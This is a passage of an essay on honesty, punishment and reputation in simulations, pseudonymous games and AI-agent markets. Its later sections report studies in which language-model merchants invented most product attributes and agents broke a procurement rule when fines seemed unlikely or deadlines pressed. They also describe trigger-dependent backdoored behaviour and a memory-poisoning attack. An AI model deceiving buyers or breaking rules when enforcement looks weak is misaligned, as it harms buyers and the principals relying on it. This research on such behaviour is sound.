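2. **Fight or flight.** The focal agent tends to flee if the signal names a higher caste or if its own resources are low. Fleeing costs it a small amount, between 0.05 and 0.1 units depending on its caste. Otherwise it fights.
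3. **Payoff.** The agent from the higher caste wins. If both belong to the same caste, the one with more resources wins. The winner's caste determines what share of the loser's resources is at stake, and the share is larger if the loser is a liar.
4. **Replacement.** An agent whose resources fall below 10% of its starting amount disappears, and a new agent of the same caste takes its place with full resources. The program picks two agents at random from that caste, and the newcomer copies the signalling strategy of the richer one.

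The extra penalty for lying is 25 percentage points, whatever the winner's caste. The number of consecutive defeats that would ruin an agent with full resources, calculated from the shares, shows the penalty's effect on survival more clearly.

| Winner's caste | Share taken from an honest loser | Share taken from a liar | Defeats that ruin an honest agent | Defeats that ruin a liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
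| High | 75% | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 50% | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| Low | 25% | 50% | 9 | 4 |

Clark and Kimbrough describe the winner as taking resources from the loser, but in their program only the focal agent's resources change. A focal agent that beats a liar gains the larger share, and the liar loses nothing. A liar is therefore punished for lying only when it is the focal agent and loses.

If the program works as described, a bluffer also gains nothing directly from lying. When a bluff scares off a focal agent, that agent loses resources by fleeing, and the bluffer's resources stay the same. In the honesty condition, b would be zero. The simulation can therefore show how quickly a penalty removes lying, but not how large the penalty must be to outweigh a real gain from lying.

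### When lying disappears

Clark and Kimbrough ran each version 30 times for two million steps, enough for each agent and its successors to be the focal agent about 666 times. They tried 256 combinations of settings. The three they report in detail use the values above, half those values and one-tenth of them.

| Settings | Low caste | Middle caste | High caste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Lying falls slowly, and some runs still have a noticeable number of liars at the end | Lying disappears fastest | Lying nearly disappears |
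| Half | Lying falls, but many more liars remain and runs differ widely | Lying disappears | About a third of agents still lie |
| One-tenth | About 85% lie until late in the run, then lying falls modestly | Lying falls but persists | No change |

Clark and Kimbrough are inconsistent about the harshest settings. They write in the abstract that severe punishment eliminates deception in the long run, but in the conclusion that the high and low castes can sustain it. The reported runs are consistent with deception declining slowly and not quite disappearing before they ended. Clark and Kimbrough note that the process is slow, and suggest that even weak outside influences might keep a real population from becoming completely honest.

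The middle caste, whose members Clark and Kimbrough describe as squeezed from above and below, becomes honest fastest at every setting. To check that the differences come from the relations between castes, they also simulated single-caste populations. In these, lying declined almost identically among middle-caste and high-caste agents, and more slowly among low-caste agents, who take smaller shares from one another.

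The lighter settings reduce the starting resources, the amount lost by fleeing, the share taken from honest losers and the share taken from liars all at once, so they do not isolate the effect of lighter punishment. At one-tenth, a high-caste winner takes 10% from a liar and 7.5% from an honest agent. Defeat is then much less dangerous for everybody, because it takes 22 consecutive defeats to ruin a liar and 30 to ruin an honest agent.

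Agents never change their own signals, so lying can decline only when agents are replaced. At the full settings, an average run replaced about 12,700 low-caste agents, 10,000 middle-caste agents and 10,200 high-caste agents. At one-tenth of those settings, it replaced 235 low-caste agents, 2,235 middle-caste agents and one high-caste agent. The high caste had roughly 1,000 members, so replacing one could hardly make it more honest.

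Clark and Kimbrough interpret the lying that persists under lighter punishment as a niche for deception, in which a few liars benefit because most signals are honest. At the half settings, high-caste liars ended up with three to four times the average resources of honest high-caste agents. But this gap could reflect age more than lying. Most of the original agents were liars, and those that were never ruined had a long time to accumulate resources, while many honest agents were recent replacements. Since a lie earns nothing directly in the program as described, slow replacement alone may explain why lying persists.

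### What happens if ruined liars return

In this simulation, replacement removes an agent that has lost nearly everything and gives its place to a newcomer that copies the strategy of a richer member of the caste. Without this copying, a harsh penalty would ruin liars but not make the population more honest.

Suppose instead that a ruined liar returned as itself, with full resources and the same false signal. Clark and Kimbrough did not simulate this, so what follows is reasoning from their rules and not a finding. Over a short period, the number of liars in a caste would be expected to change by

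H × q − L × (1 − w) × (1 − q)

where H is the number of honest agents ruined, L is the number of liars ruined, q is the chance that a newcomer copies a liar, and w is the fraction of ruined liars that return as themselves. The first part of the formula counts honest agents whose places go to liars, and the rest counts liars whose places go to honest agents. Clark and Kimbrough's rule corresponds to w = 0.

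Take a period in which punishment ruins 90 liars and 10 honest agents, and let q be one half. The figures are invented.

| Ruined liars that return as themselves | Expected change in the number of liars |
|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | −40 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | −17.5 |
| Eight in nine (w ≈ 0.89) | 0 |
| All (w = 1) | +5 |

If every ruined liar returns, the number of liars cannot fall, but it can rise, because a newcomer that replaces an honest agent may copy a liar. If ruined honest agents also returned as themselves, the share of liars would stay at 85% however harsh the penalty was.

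Harsher punishment could even raise q. It would ruin liars more often, and each one would come back with full resources. A restored liar is more likely to be the richer of the two agents that the program picks, so newcomers would copy liars more often.

The result also depends on where the new resources come from. In the simulation, newcomers receive them without anyone having to supply them. If one party controlled both the old agent and the new one and had to supply the 50 to 100 units itself, it would lose resources each time an agent was ruined. Lying would then have to bring in more than the replacements required, so the penalty would matter even though the liar returned. The simulation has no such party, and its agents cannot return under another name, a move that Friedman and Resnick analyse formally.

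### Who pays to punish

Clark and Kimbrough call the punishment in their simulation opportunistic because the punisher gains from it and loses nothing. A high-caste agent that beats an opponent gains 75% of an honest opponent's resources and 100% of a liar's. The punisher needs no preference for honesty and may be a liar itself. This resembles Tibbetts and Izzo's account of wasps that attack bluffers to gain rank, but the simulation assumes the reward and does not explain how it arises.

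Researchers have studied punishment in which the punisher also loses something, using the Philip Sidney game, a standard model of begging. The University of Maryland's *Sir Philip Sydney Game*, a teaching summary, describes a wounded officer who must decide whether to give his last water to a wounded soldier who begs for it. The soldier either begs only when in need, always begs or never begs. The officer either gives only to those who beg, always gives or never gives.

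If the soldier and the officer are related, each has some stake in the other's survival, and the game has two stable outcomes. In one, the soldier never begs, and the officer would ignore begging. In the other, the soldier begs only when in need, and the officer gives only when the soldier begs. This honest outcome is stable only if begging itself harms the soldier.

Punishment offers a way to keep begging honest when it is cheap. *Evolution of honest signaling by social punishment* (2014) describes a version of the game in which individuals can punish dishonest behaviour at their own expense. Whether punishment helped depended on what they punished:

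- Punishing liars greatly increased honesty when the conflict of interest was moderate and signals were cheap or free.
- Punishing greedy responses helped when the conflict was strong and signals were costly.
- Punishing timid or worried individuals brought no clear improvement.

These results cover a harder case than Clark and Kimbrough's, because individuals that make sacrifices to punish can lose out to those that don't. But punishing liars helped most when the two sides' interests were not too far apart.

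A system that rewards punishers avoids this problem but depends on two conditions built into the simulation. The liar must have resources, because a punisher gains nothing by beating an opponent without them. The contest must also reveal the loser's true caste without error. If punishers have to judge the evidence themselves and keep what they take, they have a reason to find honest badge bearers guilty too, which they would not have if punishing left them worse off.

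## The cheap pseudonyms game

In the caste simulation, a ruined liar never comes back. Friedman and Resnick (working paper 1999, published 2001) analysed the opposite case, in which anyone can shed a bad reputation at any time by returning under a new name. They found that most cooperation survives, but only if established members treat newcomers badly.

### Rules and payoffs

In each round, M players form random pairs, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects (cheats) without knowing what the other will do.

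| Payoff to a player who | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does, so every defection lowers the pair's total by 1. The average payoff per round is 1 if everybody cooperates and 0 if everybody defects.

After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive, so the average stay is 1/α rounds. The examples below use α = 0.1, or an average stay of ten rounds. Players do not know which round will be their last. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in it.

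A player sees her opponent's current name and everything done under that name. Before each round, she may swap her name for a new one at no charge and pass as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick optimistically assume that the public record is complete and accurate. On eBay, users apparently held back bad ratings for fear of receiving them in return, and the site's founder had to urge them to be frank.

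### Why punishing known offenders fails

Suppose that everyone cooperates with newcomers and with players who followed the rules in the last round, and defects against players who broke them. An offender regains her good standing by accepting one round of defection against her. If names are permanent, she gains 1 from her offence and has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game next round, when she would lose 2. Her expected loss is therefore 1.8, which is more than she gained.

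A player who can freely take a new name avoids the loss. The table shows what one player earns over a stay of exactly ten rounds if everybody else follows the rule.

| What the player does | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperates every time | 10 |
| Defects once, before the last round, and keeps her name | 9 |
| Defects once and takes a new name | 11 |
| Defects every time and takes a new name after each round | 20 |

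In the honesty condition, the deferred penalty D is 1.8, but the entry cost c is zero, so the offender escapes the whole penalty. Other players would soon copy her, and once everyone defects, they all earn nothing.

Players could try to deter whitewashing by punishing everyone. In the harshest version, all players defect forever after a single defection by anyone. A new name would not protect a defector from this, and in a world without mistakes the threat alone would keep everyone cooperating. But people press the wrong key, or lose their connection in the middle of a game and seem to have quit to avoid losing. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that each player does the opposite of what she intends with a small probability ε. If 1,000 players each slip once in 100 rounds, there are about ten slips per round, and only about one round in 23,000 has none. Cooperation would end almost immediately.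 Limiting the punishment to a few rounds does not help in a group of this size, because new slips keep restarting it. One malicious player could also trigger it on purpose.

### Newcomers pay their dues

The arrangement that works rewards good records instead of punishing bad ones. At the start of each round, a random number that everybody sees determines whether newcomers owe dues. If they do, an established player who meets a newcomer defects, while the newcomer cooperates and gets −1 instead of 1. This does not damage the established player's record, because she followed the rules. In rounds without dues, and whenever two newcomers or two established players meet, both cooperate. A player who breaks these rules can expect only defection under her old name, so she takes a new one and is subject to dues again.

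The dues have to be just high enough to cancel the gain from an offence. Take an offender who returns under a new name in a round with dues. With probability 0.9 she meets an established player and loses 2. With probability 0.1 she meets another newcomer and loses 1, because under her old name she could have collected dues herself. That makes 1.9 on average, and since she has only a 0.9 chance of still being in the game, her expected loss is 1.71. Her offence gained her 1, so dues must apply in 1/1.71, or about 58%, of rounds. For a large population in which mistakes are very rare, the required share d is

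d = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

Online traders had already invented similar customs. eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. When people swapped cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first and hope the other would send theirs. In the published version, Friedman and Resnick add that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices.

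### The cost to honest newcomers

When everyone follows the dues rule, nobody cheats on purpose, so none of the players who owe dues are deliberate cheats. In the group of 1,000, about 100 real newcomers arrive each round, while only about nine players come back after a slip. More than nine-tenths of the players who owe dues have therefore done nothing wrong, but exempting newcomers would also exempt anyone who had just cheated and changed her name.

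A newcomer loses 1.05 on average in her first round, slightly more than the 1 she would have earned if everybody had cooperated. Over the rest of an average stay she gets about 0.53 back by collecting dues from later arrivals, which leaves her 0.53 worse off. Someone who visits once and leaves gets nothing back, so her expected payoff is slightly below zero and she would have done better to stay away.

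Over a whole stay the average loss is 1/(2 − α), and the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α). These are the figures for populations that turn over at different speeds:

| Players replaced each round | Average stay | Rounds with dues | Loss per stay | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 58% | 0.53 | 0.947 |
| 20% | 5 rounds | 69% | 0.56 | 0.889 |
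| 25% | 4 rounds | 76% | 0.57 | 0.857 |

The loss per stay is always a little over half a unit. That is a small share of what a player could have earned in 100 rounds, but a seventh of what they could have earned in four rounds.

The figures don't include harm that is harder to count. Friedman and Resnick quote a news report about an online support group for parents of premature babies, with around 400 members. A girl who gave her age as 15 had deceived the group for months. After the group found out, many parents stopped posting, and members agreed to supply information so a coordinator could check that they were parents. Some honest newcomers found the suspicion off-putting.

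### No equilibrium does much better

Imposing dues on every newcomer for what a few might have done seems wasteful, so Friedman and Resnick looked for a better arrangement. Players could, for example, waive the dues after any round without a defection, but large groups hardly ever have such a round. They could also raise the dues after bad rounds and lower them after good ones, which would shift some of the burden towards people who had just made a mistake. The theorem shows that no such refinement can gain much. For any α below 0.3 and any average payoff even slightly above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches that payoff if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough for many of them to happen in every round. With permanent names, the average payoff comes as close to 1 as the mistakes allow.

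The proof starts with a newcomer who could immediately gain 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, then return as a newcomer in the next round. She will cooperate only if an established player's future is worth enough more than a newcomer's to make up for that 1.

In a large population, players can't reliably treat newcomers worse only in the round after somebody has deliberately cheated. Many players defect by mistake in each round, so one deliberate defection barely changes the total. Friedman and Resnick allow that a few players' defections may have an unusually large effect on the next round, but they prove that such players can make up only a tiny fraction of newcomers. Almost everyone else can expect about the same treatment under a new name whether or not they cheated. The difference in treatment between newcomers and established players therefore has to be there all the time.

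The last step is to find the least wasteful way to maintain the gap between established players and newcomers. Only defections can create a gap, and each one reduces the total payoff by one unit. When an established player defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, which widens the gap. Defections against established players, whether by newcomers or by other established players, leave established players as a group worse off and narrow the gap. The least wasteful arrangement therefore relies almost entirely on established players defecting against newcomers. With just enough of these defections to deter cheating, the average loss is α/(2 − α) per round, exactly the same as with dues. Friedman and Resnick conclude that letting newcomers start with low stakes and build up trust would be less efficient, because no one else gains what the newcomer forgoes.

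The theorem depends heavily on mistakes being common relative to the size of the group. In a small group whose members almost never make mistakes, players could go back to punishing everyone and achieve nearly full cooperation. The theorem also covers only conduct that no central authority can police, and Friedman and Resnick recommend enforcing explicit rules directly where possible. Two other assumptions probably make the result too optimistic for software agents. Every round offers the same small gain from cheating, so a player cannot behave well for a long time and then cheat when a large prize comes up. Each player also uses only one name at a time, which rules out a Sybil attack.

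### An entry fee

If every new name cost money, players could trust newcomers from the start, because a cheat would have to pay again to return under another name. Friedman and Resnick first consider dividing the fees among the existing players. The money would only move between players, and a typical player would eventually get her fee back. But people who expected to leave soon would not recover theirs, and others might stay on just to collect a share of later fees.

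The operator could keep the fees or give them to charity instead, but a fee then causes trouble when players differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick compare poor players, who value each unit of the fee as much as a unit earned in the game, with wealthy players, who value it a hundredth as much. They don't work out the amounts, but we can do so for α = 0.1. Cheating gains 1, and a cheat has a 0.9 chance of being around to pay the next fee, so to deter cheating the fee must feel like at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. An average stay with full cooperation is worth 10.

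| Entry fee | Poor players | Wealthy players |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.11 | Join and cheat | Join and cheat |
| 1.11 to 10 | Join and cooperate | Join and cheat |
| 10 to 111 | Stay away | Join and cheat |
| Above 111 | Stay away | Join and cooperate |

The table assumes that a player joins whenever the benefits of a cooperative group exceed the fee. There is no fee at which both wealthy and poor players join and cooperate. A fee high enough to deter the wealthy from cheating is more than ten times what a poor player could hope to earn, and any fee the poor can afford is too low to deter the wealthy. The same problem arises if players value money equally but benefit differently from taking part. The fee then shuts out those with the least to gain from joining.

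A system can also require work from newcomers instead of a fee, such as a slow registration process. Friedman and Resnick consider this more wasteful than charging money, because nobody receives anything from the newcomer's effort. They also mention deposits, which honest players get back, but someone with authority has to decide who has misbehaved. A plain fee doesn't require that judgment. Operators of systems for AI agents have to choose among the same options.

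### Free names that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick prefer a free name that cannot be replaced. An intermediary would issue these "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", at most one per person for each "arena", such as a games site or a family of support groups. Ordinary names would remain available, but players would defect against anyone who used one. Honest people would therefore choose the irreplaceable name, which would commit them to keeping their record. Punishing known offenders would then work again, newcomers would owe no dues, and differences in wealth would not matter.

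People in a support group for AIDS patients may not want anyone, including the intermediary, to connect their name in the group with their legal identity. A blind signature makes this possible. It uses pairs of encryption keys. The owner signs messages with a private key, which she keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each person starts with a key pair tied to her true identity, and then proceeds as follows:

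1. She generates a second key pair on her own computer. Its public key will be her pseudonym.
2. She disguises the new public key by multiplying it by a random factor that only she knows.
3. She signs the disguised key with the private key of her true identity and sends it to the intermediary.
4. The intermediary checks who she is and whether she already has a certificate for this arena. If she has none, it signs the disguised key without seeing what is underneath, and records that she has had her one certificate.
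5. She removes the random factor. What remains is the intermediary's valid signature on her undisguised pseudonym.
6. In the arena she shows this certificate and signs her messages with the pseudonym's private key. Others can verify both signatures, but nobody can trace them to her.

Removing the factor in step 5 leaves a valid signature because signing turns the factor into a number the player knows and can divide out. In the widely used RSA system, the intermediary signs a number m by raising it to a secret power d and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. A matching public power e is chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the number back. The player picks a random r and sends m × rᵉ. The intermediary returns (m × rᵉ)ᵈ, which equals mᵈ × r, and the player divides by r to get mᵈ, the signature on m.

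The scheme hides which pseudonym belongs to a person, but not that the person has one. An intermediary that watched for new pseudonyms could also guess that the newest one belonged to its most recent customer, so people would have to wait a random length of time before using theirs.

It is harder to guarantee that nobody gets a second name. A cheat could use other people's true identities to obtain more certificates. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, but that depends on what a borrower would pay and on whether the lender would suffer for the borrower's misconduct. The scheme also needs a reliable way to tie keys to real people, which did not exist on a large scale when they wrote. Modern one-per-person credentials try to provide one. The intermediary also has to be a monopoly, or at least share its list with competitors, because otherwise a person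 could get one name from each. Friedman and Resnick suggested auctioning the monopoly under a contract that fixes the price, and auditing the winner.

Someone also has to decide how wide an arena should be. If one name covers every auction site, a cheat cannot start afresh on another site, but anyone can connect all the purchases made under that name. Narrower arenas protect privacy better but give a cheat more fresh starts.

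### File-sharing networks

File-sharing networks are a practical case of the same problem, since users can download without offering anything in return. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, a 2005 survey by Feldman and Chuang, cites measurements of the Gnutella network in which about 70% of users shared no files in 2000 and 85% shared none in 2005.

In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) modelled users who differ in generosity. A user contributes if her generosity exceeds the burden of contributing, which is 1/x when a fraction x of users contribute, so the burden on each contributor grows as fewer people share files. If, for illustration, generosity is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum G, the system can sustain itself only if G is at least 4. Half the users contribute at G = 4, 72% at G = 5 and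 85% at G = 8. Below 4, each user who stops contributing increases the burden on the rest until nobody contributes.

When users aren't generous enough to sustain a system, its operators can give free-riders slower or poorer service, but a free-rider can escape this by rejoining under a new name. The remaining option is to give every newcomer poor service for a while. In the journal version, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) found that this works in many scenarios and significantly hurts the system's performance only when turnover is high.

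Friedman and Resnick's formula helps explain why turnover matters so much, even though the two models differ in other ways. Each arrival causes roughly the same loss, so the total loss depends on how often people arrive. In a stable network, a user has one bad start and then gets good service for a long time. Where most users stay only briefly, a large share of them are on probation at any moment, and nearly all of those are honest. File-sharing networks may well have these higher losses, since *Incentives in peer-to-peer systems* (2007) describes them as high-turnover systems in which most exchanges are one-off and between strangers.

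Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked which strategies would spread if players imitated successful ones. They began with tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a stranger and then copies that partner's last move. In their game, each player earns 3 when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. A whitewasher, who changes names after every round, always meets tit-for-tat players as a stranger, so she earns 5 each time while they earn 3 from one another. If tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers only some of the time, however rarely, that still does not keep whitewashers out. A fee for names does, if it is more than the extra 2 divided by the probability of another round, or about 2.22 when that probability is 0.9. The fee in Friedman and Resnick's game is also the gain from cheating divided by the chance of still being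 in the game to pay it.

Feldman and Chuang also modelled a population that shares records of past conduct. Some players help anyone with a good record and help strangers with probability t, while whitewashers help nobody and always appear as strangers. If half the records are good at the start, t must be below one half for the helpful players to win, though this doesn't guarantee that they will. Once the whitewashers are gone, average welfare is proportional to t, so a population cautious enough to beat them achieves less than half the welfare that helping every stranger would bring.

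This loss is far larger than the loss from dues in Friedman and Resnick's game, and part of the reason seems to be how the records work. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a player who turns a stranger away gets a bad record for it, and others then refuse to help her, whereas Friedman and Resnick's established players can defect against newcomers without losing their good standing. A reputation system that marks members down for being careful with strangers therefore greatly increases the losses from caution. The threshold of one half depends on the records that players begin with, though. If all the records start out good, helpful players can win at higher values of t.

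Operators may not always need to treat every newcomer with the same suspicion. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues proposed treating strangers according to how recent strangers have behaved. Operators would welcome newcomers while most were honest and become suspicious only after a wave of cheating. This avoids needlessly penalizing newcomers when cheats are rare, but Friedman and Resnick's proof suggests a weakness. In a large network, one whitewasher hardly changes the average, so she can exploit the trust that honest newcomers have earned. The policy limits the damage once many people do this, but gives each cheat little reason to stop.

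### What a newcomer's badge is worth

Friedman and Resnick's players have names and records but no badges. By the honesty condition, though, if new names are free and there is no immediate penalty, any gain from a false badge makes lying worthwhile. Receivers have little control over what a new name costs, but they control the gain, because a badge earns its bearer only what they give for it. If names are free, they have to treat a newcomer's badge as worth almost nothing until somebody tests it. If a new name costs 5 and receivers expose one lie in four, as in the earlier example, they can let an untested badge bring its bearer up to 1.25.

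Businesses can also change their names. *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics* models a market that firms can leave and re-enter under another name, and some do so if the reputation of entrants is high enough. As customers' trust in unknown names grows, more firms with a poor record will prefer to switch to a new name.

Paper wasps can give a stranger's badge more credit because they can test it immediately and bite a bluffer. An agent that shows an impressive certificate under a name created that morning faces no comparable loss if it is bluffing, unless it has lodged a deposit or somebody has vouched for it. An honest agent with a real certificate meets the same distrust when its name is new, which corresponds to the "dues" that newcomers owe in the pseudonyms game.

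How long a newcomer's probation should last depends on what the badge will eventually be worth. In the game with α = 0.1, a single round of dues can deter a gain of at most 1.71, even if dues apply every time. That would be far too little if a trusted badge allowed a theft worth 10. Receivers would then have to extend the probation or entrust the bearer with more only gradually. The length also depends on what the newcomer claims. A newcomer can prove a skill quickly by doing a difficult task, but trustworthiness takes longer to test because a cheat will also behave well while there is little to steal.

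## What punishment reaches when an AI agent can be copied

A player in the pseudonyms game can change her name, but for as long as she keeps it, her record describes the same person. Hu and colleagues argue that this isn't true of agents built on language models, because an agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. They add that a penalty attached to the name may not affect what the agent does next, and conclude that reputation can't govern such agents. Their argument is strong where a penalty has to change the agent's own behaviour, but much weaker where it takes money from whoever runs the agent.

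### An agent made of replaceable parts

An agent combines a model, whose weights are the numbers learned in training, with a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions. It also has tools, an external memory, software that organises its work, and a context, which is the text it is currently working from. An operator can replace any of these and keep the agent's name. Such changes can greatly affect its behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite research in which giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

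Hu and colleagues argue that such an agent lacks four properties that reputation depends on. One is identifiability, which means others can tell whom a record describes. A registered name or digital wallet identifies only what they call the container. An operator can keep a good name and swap the parts behind it, or copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from the resemblance. The operator can also whitewash, as in the pseudonyms game.

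Predictability means that past conduct indicates future conduct. But providers update the models behind named agents without notice, and the old ratings stay in place. Some models also behave well in every test and change their behavior only when a particular trigger appears. Credibility means that a good score indicates trustworthiness. But an agent can build a record within hours through many small, honest transactions and then cheat on a large one.

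Rehabilitability means punishment can reform the offender. A model's weights don't change while it is in use, so a bad experience isn't recorded in them. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may apologise and promise to do better, but the promise disappears when the operator clears the context.

For similar reasons, they reject all four justifications of punishment they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Deterrence fails because the agent's expectation of punishment does not carry over from one session to the next. Retribution requires an offender that can suffer. Incapacitation fails if an identical copy can replace a deleted agent in seconds. Rehabilitation requires an offender that can change through experience.

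In Friedman and Resnick's model, most cooperation survives even when participants can freely change names, as long as newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Hu and colleagues overstate this part of their case by citing the model as proof that cooperation collapses under those conditions.

### The comparison with dissociative identity disorder

The title *Dissociative Identity* refers to a psychiatric disorder in which a person has two or more distinct personality states, with gaps in memory. If one state commits a crime, a court must decide whom to hold responsible. Hu and colleagues describe three approaches set out by the legal scholar Elyn Saks. A court can treat each state as a separate person, treat the states as symptoms, or hold the body responsible regardless of which state was in control. Courts have not settled on any of them.

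Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case than people with the disorder, who at least keep one body. They apply a test of personal identity based on continuity of memory, character and body, and find that agents fail on all three.

The comparison is a good reason not to blame an agent, but it matters less to whether penalties can discourage misconduct. The legal dispute is largely about who deserves punishment, and a fine can change behaviour without settling that question. Companies have no bodies either, but Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people who can suffer, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. The same reply works for any agent that has a principal. A court or platform could treat the principal as the law might treat the body, and hold it responsible for whatever ran under its name.

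### Constraints before the act

Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents in advance than punish them afterwards. They propose three mechanisms:

- **Configuration binding** uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation.
- **Real-time monitoring** compares an agent's actions with a declared specification and looks for sudden changes in behaviour.
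- **Automated intervention** restricts, quarantines or shuts down an agent that departs from the specification.

They acknowledge that these proposals are unfinished. Configuration binding has what they call a granularity problem, because somebody has to decide which changes count. An agent's memory changes with ordinary use, so a strict rule would keep turning honest agents back into newcomers by resetting their reputations, which the system still relies on.

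Intervention can stop a harmful act, which is an advantage over a bad rating that arrives later. But intervention does little to discourage the next attempt if the principal loses nothing and can launch another copy.

### Where a penalty can land

"Punishing an agent" can mean at least six things, depending on who or what bears the loss. Hu and colleagues discuss most of these bearers but don't compare them one by one. The table compares them based on how agents are built, assuming that the principal restarts a punished agent as a fresh copy under a new name.

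| Bearer | Possible penalty | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | A platform shuts it down, or a reprimand enters its context | Nothing remains of the penalty |
| Memory | A stored record of the loss influences later decisions | The record is gone unless the principal copies it across |
| Account | Bad ratings, fewer customers, exclusion | The penalty stays with the old name, and the principal pays the entry cost of a new one |
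| Weights | The developer retrains or withdraws the model | The change remains if the copy uses the same model |
| Deposit | The platform seizes it | The money is still gone, and the new account may need another deposit |
| Principal | A fine, a lawsuit or a ban | A paid fine remains, but a ban works only if others can link the new agent to its principal |

In the honesty condition, penalties on the account count as deferred, while a seized deposit or a paid fine counts as immediate.

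The weights survive a restart, but they are a poor target for punishment. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most AI agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Retraining a model because one principal misused it would affect many others who had done nothing wrong. The offender might also switch to another model.

Memory can carry a lesson from one task to the next, but the principal usually controls that memory. It can keep the lesson if it wants an honest agent, or delete it if lying is profitable. Outsiders can also tamper with an agent's memory. Hu and colleagues report an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, using only ordinary queries.

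### A market of lying merchants

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lasting reputation changes what agents do. Language models played merchants who wrote product listings in a simulated market. The researchers withheld some of each product's true attributes and counted how many of the attributes a merchant added were false. Even when told to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, depending on the model.

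The simulated platform could not check the listings. It saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, and reduced a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

k × (1 + 3.6r) × max(0, complaint rate − 0.075)

where k sets the overall severity. The allowance of 0.075 covers the mistaken complaints that honest merchants receive. The penalty rises with r because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie draws fewer complaints. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the allowance. Merchants with a low reputation sold less, which protects buyers even from an agent that goes on lying.

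Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market to test whether the penalty also changed the merchants' conduct. Each version had 30 merchants and lasted six rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random draws of the market and four models.

| Penalty for complaints | Note added to the merchant's context | Effect on false attributes |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Merchants lied freely |
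| No | A generic prompt to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | The same generic prompt | Almost none |
| Yes | After a fall in reputation, a reminder to watch reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them | The false share fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model |

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. The reminder did, although it never mentioned honesty. Without a persistent memory, merchants started lying again once their reputation recovered. When the software kept the lesson for the rest of the run, the share of false attributes settled at about 16% and 20% for the two models that had lied most.

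These results support Hu and colleagues on the importance of memory, but not their view that memory outside the model can't make a sanction last. Self-interest is a doubtful explanation for the change, though Yang and colleagues favor it because the reminder appeared only after a real loss. When they showed a version of the reminder in every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the loss may have served mainly to trigger an instruction. The reminder also runs on the merchant's side, and a principal that profits from false listings has little reason to install it. In addition, merchants in the experiment could not escape a bad reputation by opening a new account.

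### Fines that an agent only reads about

A penalty can also influence an agent before anyone imposes it, if the prompt describes it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a toner cartridge supplier for a company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier offered faster delivery and better quality for $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the fine, and ran each version 25 times per model.

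Breaking the rule therefore saved the company $2,400. The small fine was also $2,400, but the prompt described an audit as unlikely, so the expected fine was well below the saving. The large fine was $7,200, and the prompt described an audit as likely. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Its compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine.

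Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. The agents may have done the same, but they had also read in the prompt that enforcement was weak, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100% compliance when the rule was a command and the fine was small, although Okamoto and colleagues write that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in all the models. With a more neutral wording, half the models complied less when the prompt included the small fine.

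News of other companies' punishment also had a large effect. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials. When the prompt added that a peer had been fined, it complied in 92%. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. Each figure rests on at most 25 answers, but the differences are far too large to be noise. These results count against Hu and colleagues' claim that agents cannot learn from one another's punishment because each works within its own context. Somebody has to add the news to that context, but a platform or a principal could do this automatically.

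The company would pay the fine in this experiment, so the agents were responding to a possible loss to their principal. They could do this without remembering earlier punishment or being able to suffer. But the effect of a penalty described in a prompt depends on what else is in the prompt. When the wording was neutral and the fine was small, mentioning an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models.

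### Enforcement by a platform and by other agents

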